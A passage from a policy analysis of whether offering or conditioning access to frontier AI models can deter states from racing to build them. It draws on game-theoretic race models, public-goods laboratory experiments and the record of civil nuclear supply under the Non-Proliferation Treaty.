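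Sharing safety know-how carries a related risk, because a modest safety improvement can lead states to deploy more readily and make a disaster more likely overall. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical cases, with fairly low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version before mastering it if the risk of disaster from each deployment is above about 20 per cent. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work on powerful weapons technologies until it reduces the risk substantially. This is a reason for caution about publishing every safety finding, though it seems weaker for civilian systems that companies will release anyway.

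### Sharing the prize

Dennis and colleagues note that a state has less reason to race if losing would harm it less. A leading state could reduce that harm by promising other states part of the financial gains from AI, though the effect depends on which states qualify for a share.

In the example, suppose that the follower already has a strength of 8 and the leader promises a share worth 3.

| Arrangement | Value of staying out | Value of racing | Advantage of staying out |
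|---|---|---|---|
| No share | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Every state that does not win gets 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Only states that stay out get 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| The winner, whichever state it is, pays the other 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

If every state that doesn't win gets the share, the follower can race and still collect 3 when it loses, so it gives up the share only if it wins, which happens 44 per cent of the time. If only states that stay out get the share, the follower gives up the whole 3 by entering. To keep the follower out, the share has to be worth about 2.1 if it is promised to every loser, but a little under 1 if it is promised only to states that stay out. The leader is better off keeping the follower out with either promise, because giving up 3 leaves it with 7, while its expected prize is only 5.6 if the follower races.

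The last row of the table shows that a mutual promise also works fairly well, because it makes winning less valuable to the follower. But each state has to believe that the other would keep its promise to pay.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a mutual promise between two states that are already racing. An AI system worth V works with probability π, and otherwise each state suffers a catastrophe that costs it D. The first state to deploy pays an investment cost I, and the other gets a share S of the system's value. Going first is better than following if

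V > I / (π(1 − 2S))

The size of the catastrophe, D, does not appear in this condition because each state suffers the same catastrophe whichever of them deploys. A larger potential catastrophe therefore gives neither state more reason to wait. Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region".

Sharing the prize can remove this region. The share must be at least

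S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

for the states to wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two of them together. If I is 1 and the system works 90 per cent of the time, a catastrophe that costs each state 10 requires a share of one third. If it costs each of them 100, the share is 48 per cent, and it approaches one half as the cost grows. It follows from the payoffs that some share below one half is enough, but its size depends on the investment cost, the chance of success and the cost of catastrophe. Nobody knows the last two with any confidence.

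D disappears only under the strong assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits, and with the same chance of disaster. If waiting could mean that nobody deployed, it would offer some protection and D would matter again. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

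The winner also has to keep its promise after it has won. In Tan's account, it then dominates the loser militarily, politically and economically, and it is hard to see who could make it comply. A treaty clause helps only if the loser can still enforce it or the winner cares about its reputation with others.

Even an equal split of the prize may fail if each state thinks it is the safer developer, because sharing the prize doesn't address the fear that the other side will make a terrible mistake. Suppose a state believes its own system would work 90 per cent of the time and its rival's only 85 per cent. If a catastrophe would cause harm of 100, deploying first appears to reduce the state's expected harm by 5, which is more than the investment of 1. Under Tan's payoffs, it would therefore deploy first despite an agreement to split the prize equally.

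### Use, money and know-how

Access to a hosted model gives a state some of the benefits of AI without giving it the weights or the methods behind them. A state benefits from this access if it stays out of the race to build frontier AI or if it races and loses, but a state that wins has its own model and no longer needs the access.

A follower whose strength is 6 without any help expects to gain 0.25 from racing, so it enters. If every state can use the leader's model, and this access is worth 2 to any state that doesn't win, staying out is worth 2 and racing 1.5, so the follower stays out. If the supplier then excludes the follower for refusing a safety commitment, staying out is worth nothing, and the follower goes back to racing, so the attempt to obtain its signature produces another frontier developer.

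This argument for unconditional access applies only to states that could build frontier models. The supplier could instead offer access on condition that the state builds none, which would deter racing more strongly. But that condition is much more demanding for a capable state than testing or incident reporting.

Free access discourages a state from building its own model only if the access is dependable. In the example, the follower builds if it thinks it has less than a one in three chance of keeping its access. A supplier that often cuts off foreign users could therefore encourage them to build even while its models remain available.

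Using a foreign model can also help a state train its own, which gives it more reason to race. If access raises the follower in the original example from 4 to 6, racing would be worthwhile if the access itself had no value. With access worth 2 to any state that doesn't win, staying out is still better for the follower by 0.5. If access instead raises it to 8, racing is very slightly better. Neither Stafford and colleagues nor Tan includes this effect, and its real size could easily determine whether a state with access chooses to race.

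Transferring weights or know-how is more likely to create a competitor. The recipient can build on what it receives, and the supplier can't take it back if the recipient decides to race. The risk from giving money is somewhere in between. A supplier can stop regular payments, but the recipient may already have spent earlier ones on chips and researchers. Sharing proceeds only after the race has ended avoids this problem, though the recipient then has to trust the winner to pay.

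### Trading know-how for restraint

A leader might still share know-how in exchange for a laggard staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another draft, models a bargain of this kind. Two states build up knowledge through research, which costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. At some unknown point the research produces "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits the state that reaches it and harms the other. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If either state breaks the deal, they go back to competing permanently.

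If the leader shares know-how and the laggard agrees to stop racing, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for the research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Sharing also keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. If the leader pays cash instead, the gap widens until the laggard may no longer be able to compete, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance, and the leader, expecting that, won't agree to pay in the first place. Cash deals don't always fail this way, and in some cases they work where sharing know-how doesn't.

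Stafford and Trager mention use through an API as another way to compensate the laggard. They don't model it separately, but it seems to share the weakness of cash. A state that relies on hosted access and does no research of its own falls further behind as a developer, so its threat to build becomes less credible. The supplier can then worsen the terms. A capable state might reasonably accept free access and keep a small research programme as insurance.

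The bargain also depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one numerical example, it worked only when the gap was exactly two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind preferred to race, and a leader three or more ahead preferred not to share. With a penalty for losing of 1 instead of 4, no gap worked, because the leader no longer had enough reason to avoid a race. A laggard that is far behind may also give up without any deal if ordinary advances in AI are worth little to it.

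In a version of the model where the laggard can do research that the leader cannot monitor, the deal still holds under some conditions, such as when the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents are very damaging. Cheating has limited appeal because the laggard would be paying for discoveries that it would otherwise get for free.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is less encouraging about an agreement to pause frontier development. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion. As the gap closes, there is less to learn from the leader, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

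During a pause, however, both countries' computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed research after two years could catch up in 5.7 months. This leaves the leader less time to respond, so the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. In the scenario, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of them after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

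If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in only 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A supplier that gives a rival chips in return for a promise to pause may therefore make that promise harder to enforce. This partly conflicts with Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the laggard must stay close enough to threaten a race. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and many come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are not forecasts.

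### What depends on the assumptions

Across a wide range of values, a share restricted to states that stay out deters racing more than an equal share for every loser, as long as a state that races might lose. Whether shared know-how draws a state into the race depends much more on the numbers. In the worked example, a follower with a strength of 8 enters because its chance of winning is proportional to its strength. If the chances depended on the square of each state's strength, entering would gain it only 0.4, and if they depended on the cube, it would lose 0.1 by entering and would stay out.

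A contest in which small advantages matter this much may discourage weak entrants, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that such decisive races are usually more dangerous. The states that do compete have more to gain from a small lead, and they can get one by neglecting safety.

Stafford and colleagues' findings about catching up are also somewhat optimistic, because when their model has several equilibria, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Real governments might fail to coordinate on it, especially if they misjudge each other's intentions.

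Models like these can reveal mechanisms that are easy to miss, such as a safety condition on access pushing a state that refuses it to build its own AI. They can't show how many states are close enough to the threshold for this to matter, because nobody has the necessary estimates of enmity, costs and chances of winning. They also mostly treat second place as defeat. A government that wants its own AI model for hospitals, defence or independence from foreign companies may be content with one a year behind the best. A promised share of the winner's prize might not dissuade it from building, but dependable access to a good model could.

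## Laboratory experiments on excluding outsiders from benefits

In the models so far, governments calculate correctly and expect others to do the same. In laboratory experiments, real people make the choices, playing for small amounts of money. The most relevant experiments use a public goods game, in which each player can keep some money or pay it into a common pot that benefits everyone. Each player has a reason to free-ride by keeping the money. Researchers can add a rule that excludes players who don't pay from the pot's benefits and see how behaviour changes.

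### Linking trade to a public good

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment comes closest to conditional access. They tested their model of tipping points on 600 students at two German universities, who played in groups of five. A player who kept the money got 5 tokens, while each contribution gave 2 tokens to every player, including the contributor. Contributing therefore cost a player a net 3 tokens and gave the other four a total of 8.

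The players also gained from trading with each other. In the unlinked game, everyone got the full gains from trade regardless of what they contributed, as under unconditional access. In the linked game, contributors traded only with contributors, and non-contributors only with each other. A lone non-contributor therefore saved 3 tokens but lost the full gains from trade, which were 12 tokens in some groups and 4 in others. The students saw only coloured cards and tables of payoffs, and the instructions did not mention trade or public goods.

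Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted on which game to play for the next five. It repeated this vote three more times. In some groups, a single vote imposed the linked game on everyone, and each player could still choose whether to contribute. In others, linkage needed a majority, and anyone who had voted for it had to contribute. The researchers set the majority at the tipping point, which was three out of five when trade was worth 12 and four out of five when it was worth 4.

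Twenty groups played under each combination of rules. The table compares the first five rounds with the last five. The final column gives the average for all groups, including those that rejected linkage.

| Gains from trade and voting rule | Contributions before any vote | Groups choosing linkage at the last vote | Contributions with linkage | Contributions without linkage | Contributions in all groups at the end |
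|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens, one vote enough | 40% | 80% | 94% | 17% | 79% |
| 12 tokens, binding majority | 44% | 95% | 99% | 36% | 96% |
| 4 tokens, one vote enough | 46% | 75% | 72% | 18% | 59% |
| 4 tokens, binding majority | 40% | 75% | 100% | 25% | 81% |

Groups with linkage contributed much more than groups without it, but part of this difference may arise because cooperative people are more willing both to vote for linkage and to contribute. The final column avoids this problem, and it shows a large rise from the first five rounds in every row except the third, where the rise is smaller. Practice is unlikely to explain the rise, since contributions in games like this usually fall with repetition. With a binding majority, however, some of the rise is automatic, because the rule alone guaranteed contributions of at least 60 per cent in linked groups when trade was worth 12,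 and 80 per cent when it was worth 4.

Higher contributions did not always raise players' earnings. When trade was worth 4 and one vote was enough, all 20 groups played the linked game after the first vote. Contributions rose from 46 to 58 per cent, but average earnings fell from 11.3 to 10.8 tokens a round because contributors and non-contributors had stopped trading with each other. When trade was worth 12, average contributions rose from 40 to about 75 per cent after the first vote under the same rule, and earnings hardly changed.

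When groups failed to get enough contributors under linkage, they kept failing or went back to the unlinked game in 15 of 18 cases. Groups that needed a binding majority were slower to try linkage. At the first vote, half of them adopted it when trade was worth 12, and 40 per cent did when it was worth 4. Once they adopted it, nearly everyone contributed.

A majority vote without the duty to contribute worked no better than letting one player decide. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that linkage needs both a majority and a commitment by that majority to contribute. This supports a ratification threshold for an AI treaty, but it is less relevant to a single supplier whose terms for each state don't depend on how many others sign.

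### Deposits and the problem of partial membership

A treaty could also take money from its members in advance and return it if they comply. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, says that a penalty has to be large enough to deter violations and that members have to believe someone will impose it. A deposit makes the penalty easier to believe because the state has already handed over the money. A supplier that withdraws a model, by contrast, loses a paying customer.

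Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested refundable deposits in the laboratory. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who kept their promises got their deposits back. If too few joined, the deposits were returned and everyone played an ordinary public goods game. The players achieved nearly all the possible gains when the agreement required everyone to join. Deposits were far less effective when only some players had to join, and in some cases the deposits disrupted cooperation.

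Barrett and Dannenberg's payoffs help explain why the membership rule can matter so much. If an agreement needs all five players, each gets 10 tokens if everyone joins and 5 if anyone refuses, so nobody gains by staying out. If the agreement needs only four, each member gets 8, while the outsider keeps 5 and also gets 8, for a total of 13. Each player would rather be the outsider, so the agreement may never form. A deposit can stop members from cheating, but it doesn't give the outsider a reason to join.

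Two other experiments had similar results. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that coalitions did poorly when players were free to stay out. When everyone had to negotiate over the smallest contribution that all would accept, groups often came close to the best possible result. McEvoy (2008) let coalition members break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement. Members then provided less of the public good, partly because many cheated and partly because a stable coalition needed more members. Provision rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everyone joined.

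Requiring everyone to join is much harder among governments. No one can make a sovereign state negotiate, and a single refusal would block the agreement. Given American opposition to global AI regulation, such a rule would probably produce no agreement.

The size of a deposit may matter less than the theory implies. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits still worked well when players were uncertain how much the public good would benefit them. Even deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable seemed to help. They suggest that paying a deposit helped players coordinate. A state might similarly reassure others by paying for a testing institute before it receives access, even if losing that money would be a minor penalty.

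### Expelling members who do not contribute

A state that has signed and received access could still break its promises and lose access to the model. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, studied a similar threat with 128 students at Brown University, who played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. In each round, students received 10 experimental dollars and chose how much to contribute. Each dollar contributed paid 20 cents to every group member, so the contributor lost 80 cents while the group received $3.20 in total.

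In the version with expulsion, the students saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to remove anyone. If at least half the group voted against a student, that student moved to a second group for the remaining rounds and received only 5 dollars a round. Everyone who had voted to expel the student paid 25 experimental cents, worth about one real cent.

Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 per cent of the available money in the first round to 31 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, they began at 83 per cent and reached about 98 per cent by round 12. Students who started with expulsion, and so had no earlier game to learn from, contributed 87 per cent in their first round. Average contributions were higher in all 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it, even counting the players who had been expelled.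 Average earnings were higher too.

The groups achieved this while expelling fewer than three of their 16 members on average. Votes that fell short of expulsion served as warnings, and players who received them tended to contribute more in the next round. Most expelled players soon stopped contributing altogether, because there were too few of them in the second group to make contributing worthwhile.

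Expulsion cost members much more than they could gain by cheating. If everyone contributed fully, each member earned 32 dollars a round. A member who kept the money while the others contributed earned 40 that round, but could expect only about 5 a round after being expelled. A cheater therefore gained 8 dollars once and lost about 27 in every remaining round. Losing access to an ordinary chatbot would hurt few states that much relative to the burden of their commitments.

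Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when players could no longer vote to expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think relying so heavily on the threat of expulsion kept players from learning to trust each other. Compliance with an AI agreement might collapse in the same way if signing brought permanent access, or if a rival released an equivalent model.

Lowen and Schmitt (2013), in *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed players to vote on expulsion only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. In one version, players could also vote after the tenth round to punish those who remained, which raised contributions before that vote. A supplier might get a similar effect by scheduling a second review of access.

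Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, found that punishment increased cooperation more than rewards did when players had to take part, but rewards had the stronger effect when participation was voluntary. They suggest that a reward may lead people to expect more from cooperating and better behaviour from others. If a government lost a model that its hospitals already use, it would probably see this as a punishment, but it might see early access to a new model as a reward. If the finding applies to states that can switch suppliers, a supplier would do better to attach conditions to new models than to threaten existing access.

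### How the incentives change outside the laboratory

Researchers set the rules in these experiments, so they can compare people who face exclusion with people who do not. Assigning players to groups at random also keeps friends or especially cooperative people from choosing the same group. The results are good evidence that people contribute more to avoid losing a benefit when they know what it is worth and what they must do to keep it, but states often know neither of these things.

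In Barrett and Dannenberg's linked game, exclusion was automatic, so selectivity was perfect. If everyone else contributed, a player would still do best by contributing as long as selectivity was at least 25 per cent when trade was worth 12 tokens, or at least 75 per cent when it was worth 4. Even with perfect selectivity, a player would do better by not contributing if they could replace more than 9 of the 12 tokens elsewhere, or more than 1 of the 4.

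Compliance was also much easier to judge than it would be under an AI agreement. The students saw exact contributions after every round, and in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, groups expelled only their lowest contributor or their two lowest together. An AI supplier would have to decide whether a delayed incident report was a breach or an honest mistake, possibly while the state was refusing to let inspectors in. It might also tolerate a breach by an important ally.

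The players in these experiments had roughly equal power, and each kept the money they earned. A frontier supplier, by contrast, can act without a majority vote, and the recipient may have no comparable way to respond. The experiments also leave out domestic politics, so they do not show how a divided government would decide or whether voters would resent foreign pressure enough to reject an agreement that benefited them.

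None of the experiments described here involved AI or a single supplier controlling a product that the other players wanted. A closer test would make one player the supplier and randomly assign groups to unconditional access, access in return for signing an agreement, or access that depends on continued compliance. Researchers could vary the quality of a rival product and charge the supplier for each exclusion, and they would need to let the supplier break its promises. A survey experiment could put the same choices to officials or voters, which would capture more of the domestic politics, though people may support a hypothetical agreement more readily than one that requires them to give something up.

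The supplier's losses would be especially important to include. Brown students were willing to spend about one real cent each to expel someone, and they also gave up whatever that person would have contributed later. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that rational players who cared only about money, and knew the others did too, would never vote to expel anyone. They take the votes as evidence that some people are willing to pay to punish free riders. An AI company might be much less willing to exclude a country if it would lose a contract with that country's national health service.

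## The record of civil nuclear supply

Governments have sold each other reactors and nuclear fuel for about seventy years, at first with few conditions and later with strict ones. Power reactors produce plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, so suppliers have always had a reason to ask what a buyer intends. Unlike the models and experiments, this record covers real governments whose suppliers changed the terms. But the terms were not assigned at random, and fewer than 20 countries sought nuclear weapons in the half-century after 1954, so it is often hard to separate the effect of a new supply rule from that of wars, alliances and changes of government around the same time.

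### How the conditions tightened

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. A 1946 law barred nearly all sharing, but the Soviet Union and Britain soon built their own bombs. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, the programme that some AI proposals now take as a model, and Congress relaxed the law the following year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Under its statute, it must work to "accelerate and enlarge" the peaceful contribution of atomic energy and also ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. These two tasks can conflict. To guard against military use, the IAEA applies safeguards, a system of material accounts, cameras and inspections that can reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material.

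Early buyers often gave only a written promise. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully but accepted no inspections of the reactor. It later extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and used it in a device it exploded in May 1974. India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, which neither contract had explicitly ruled out, and denied breaking its promise. A promise to use an AI model "responsibly" would be open to the same kind of dispute over what it allows.

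The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and under Article III they accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five states that tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals and promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

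At first, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its members hardly any advantage as buyers, although it resembled conditional access. Article III also let suppliers sell to non-members, provided that safeguards covered the exported goods. A non-member could therefore buy an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one beside it. Members could not do this, so joining added a burden without giving a state much better access to supplies.

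After India's test, the main suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on export rules. The United States also put pressure on particular sales. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists five countries that tried in the 1970s to import plants for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing): Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case, the United States stopped the export or secured tighter safeguards, at least in part.

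The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by making American exports conditional on safeguards at all of a recipient's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule only in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq had uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Until then, a state that refused the American terms could often buy from another supplier. The United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station soon after the 1978 law took effect, but India did not open its other facilities to inspectors. France took over as the fuel supplier in 1982, and China and Russia later sold fuel for the plant too.

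The table compares what a non-member had to accept when it bought nuclear technology with what the treaty required of a member without nuclear weapons.

| Period | Safeguards on a non-member that buys | Safeguards on a member without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 1978 | On its imports | On all its nuclear material |
| 1978 to 1992 | On everything if it buys from the United States, but often only on its imports if it buys elsewhere | On all its nuclear material |
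| After 1992 | On everything, except under older contracts | On all its nuclear material |
| India after 2008 | On its imports and the facilities it declares civil | On all its nuclear material |

### What India got in 2008

India never signed the treaty. Between 1992 and 2008 it could buy very little foreign fuel or equipment except under older contracts, and by the end of that period a uranium shortage had left its reactors running well below capacity. India wanted access, and its domestic supply was a poor substitute, but it still refused to give up its nuclear weapons, which it tested again in 1998. For India, the burden of joining the treaty outweighed even a large access gap.

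According to a U.S. Senate report on the deal, President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh in July 2005 that he would work with other governments to change international rules so that India could have full civil nuclear trade, including prompt consideration of fuel for Tarapur. In return, Singh said that India would take on the same responsibilities as other countries with advanced nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its 1992 rule in September 2008.

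India's main undertakings were to:

- separate its civil facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under safeguards, including 14 of the 22 power reactors that it had or was building;
- sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access (India's version is much narrower than the standard one);
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that did not already have it, and tighten its export controls.

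Several of these commitments changed little. India's test moratorium dated from 1998. Six of the 14 reactors already had safeguards or were due to get them under earlier contracts, so the plan extended safeguards to eight more. Kazi, in a brief for an Indian think tank, defends India's export controls by citing a law India passed in May 2005, two months before the agreement with Bush. That timing could also suggest that the United States was partly rewarding India for things India would have done anyway.

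India kept its weapons, the right to make more, and eight power reactors that inspectors could not enter. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006), Rice answered that no treaty member could legitimately supply fuel to reactors outside safeguards, and acknowledged that India had not publicly committed to declaring its strategic facilities to the IAEA.

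Critics objected that a ban on fuelling military reactors achieves little if India can run its civil reactors on imported uranium and save its own for bombs. Hosted AI could raise a similar problem, because a government that uses a foreign model for office work can move its own engineers and computing power to a military project, and the supplier would see no sign of this in the traffic it monitors.

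The exemption is the closest nuclear parallel to giving a non-signatory free access, but India did have to accept some conditions. These were weaker than the treaty's, yet they led to some inspections that sixteen years of near-exclusion had not produced. Similarly, in Nordhaus's simulations, a modest target attracted regions that stayed out under a demanding one. However, the new inspections covered only the reactors India was willing to show. An AI agreement that covered a country's commercial data centres but not its military ones would have the same weakness.

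India also sought to avoid depending on the suppliers' goodwill. As part of India's 2006 plan for separating its facilities, the United States agreed to support a fuel reserve that would protect Indian reactors from any interruption in supply. A government can store uranium for years but cannot store hosted access to a model. The nearest equivalent would be a private copy of the weights, which a supplier is much less likely to hand over.

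### How other states responded

Pakistan had also stayed outside the treaty and had nuclear weapons. Kazi thought that India's example was leading Pakistan to prepare a request for similar cooperation. The United States turned Pakistan down. China had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in the Punjab, and was building a second. After India's exemption, China agreed to build two more there, and later two much larger ones near Karachi. China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, so the 1992 rule applied to it. It argued that the new Chashma reactors fell under an agreement with Pakistan that predated its membership. Other members disputed this, but the group's guidelines are voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking them.

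China had been supplying Pakistan since the early 1990s, before India's exemption, and its legal argument did not depend on India's case. The exemption probably made objections harder to press, because the governments that wanted to hold China to the rule had just waived it for a partner of their own. It is impossible to know whether China would otherwise have held back. Pakistan got its reactors under safeguards that covered the imports but not its weapons facilities.

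Members of the treaty had more reason to feel cheated. They had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for access to civil nuclear supplies, and now a state that had refused to do so could buy them too. Yet no member left in the ten years after the exemption. In December 2008 Brazil published a defence strategy that rejected further inspection duties, but it cited the nuclear powers' failure to disarm. By contrast, in May 2009, eight months after the exemption, the United Arab Emirates made an agreement with the United States that became the model for asking buyers to give up enrichment and reprocessing, according to Arms Control Today's *Officials Spell Out Nuclear Trade Policy*.

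Free access might still weaken a treaty, even though this exemption did not obviously do so. Few members could have expected the treatment that India received as a huge market and a possible counterweight to China. In the earlier example, the access gap is 3, the commitments impose a burden of 2 and signing brings a separate benefit of 0.5, so a state joins unless it puts its own chance of an exemption above one half. For most governments that chance was close to zero. Existing members also had a reason to stay that was unrelated to trade, since a state that leaves the treaty alarms its neighbours. If suppliers had announced in 1970 that no state would ever need to join in order to buy, the result might have been quite different, but the nuclear record contains no such test. The closest is the period before 1978, when many states joined even though the treaty gave them little advantage as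 buyers, but most of them gave up very little by joining because they did not want a bomb.

### Does civil supply spread weapons?

Supplying civil nuclear technology could also affect proliferation directly, regardless of its effect on treaty membership. If civil nuclear assistance makes it easier to build a bomb, a supplier that offers reactors to attract treaty members could persuade more states to sign while also increasing the risk of proliferation.

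Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and tested them statistically against the record of weapons programmes. The relationship held even for apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

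*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) studied the IAEA's own Technical Cooperation programme, which Fuhrmann's agreements do not cover. States that received the programme's help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons. This is a problem for proposals that an international body reward its members with technology, because the IAEA also inspects its members.

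Correlations like these may partly reflect who asks for help and who gets it. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civil technology as training or as cover. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* uses the same agreements to show that suppliers choose partners mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening ties with friendly states, and finds very little evidence that concern about proliferation guides them. Recipients therefore differ from other countries in ways that might affect whether they seek weapons.

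The agreements are also an imperfect measure of what countries received. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) collects replies to Fuhrmann from four critics, along with his response. One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, had linked the spread of weapons in his own research to a narrower category, transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs.

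Miller tested whether power reactors themselves were linked to weapons programmes. For every country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year.

| Definition of a nuclear energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with an energy programme | Yearly chance without one |
|---|---|---|
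| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The 0.51 per cent in the second row, which appears to support Fuhrmann, comes from only about four weapons programmes in 780 country-years. One of them is Iran's, which began while construction of its power reactor was suspended, and without Iran the difference is no longer close to statistical significance. Miller also ran nine regressions, some of which controlled for wealth and industry or for political factors such as rivalries and alliances. Seven associated energy programmes with less pursuit of weapons, but no effect was statistically significant. In the regression that used the broad measure and controlled for wealth and industry, an energy programme was associated with 40 per cent higher odds of seeking weapons, and industrial capacity with odds about seven times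 as high.

Energy programmes also did not clearly help states to finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries with both an energy programme and a weapons programme succeeded (44 per cent), against three of the eight with only a weapons programme (38 per cent). These totals are so small that reclassifying one country changes the rates considerably. If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, because a consortium briefly worked on reactors there, the rates become 50 per cent with an energy programme and 29 per cent without.

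Miller had so few cases that he could easily have missed a moderate effect, but his results count against a large one. They are compatible with Fuhrmann's because the two measured different things. Fuhrmann looked at cooperation agreements, such as those to train scientists, which give a state knowledge that it keeps. Miller looked at energy programmes, and a working power reactor makes a state depend on foreign companies for fuel and parts. He argues that this dependence restrains the state because foreign intelligence agencies have more to watch and sanctions would do more damage. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. States that wanted secrecy did better without an energy programme. Iraq came within a few years of a simple bomb in the 1980s, partly because American intelligence expected it to start with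 a power reactor.

Hymans (2011) argues in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that civil nuclear help may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build nuclear weapons. His case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which considered building a bomb but never took major steps towards one.

For AI, these findings suggest that the form of access matters more than the amount. Hosted access, like imported reactor fuel, makes the recipient dependent on the supplier and gives the supplier something to monitor. Training methods and model weights are closer to the sensitive transfers that worried Kroenig. This fits the race models discussed earlier, in which shared know-how could draw a follower into the race, while access to a hosted model gave it a reason to stay out.

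### Did conditions make states join?

None of those studies measured whether conditions on supply persuaded states to accept the treaty. The evidence on that question comes mostly from individual countries, and Egypt is one of the clearest cases. It signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until February 1981, when it wanted to buy power reactors from Western suppliers. It concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States later that year. Other things had also changed, including Egypt's peace with Israel in 1979, but the timing suggests that access to reactors influenced the decision.

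Egypt also shows how such leverage can fade. Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, notes that Egypt now buys its nuclear technology from Russia and China and has not accepted an Additional Protocol. She warns that the whole system of controls could weaken if suppliers that care less about proliferation offer better technology or easier terms.

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa give less support to the view that denial works. The United States demanded in 1978 that they open every facility to inspection, and all three refused for more than a decade. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, as apartheid was ending. Argentina and Brazil accepted full safeguards the same year, after returning to civilian rule, and joined the treaty in 1995 and 1998. Restrictions on supply may have made refusing harder, but domestic politics explains the timing better. The 1992 rule then had few targets left, and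 the most important of them, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty.

In a later book, *The Hegemon's Toolkit* (2022), Gibbons attributes the treaty's wide membership largely to decades of American effort to win governments over. Nuclear trade was only one of the many tools Washington used, so a high rate of membership does not show how much the trade contributed.

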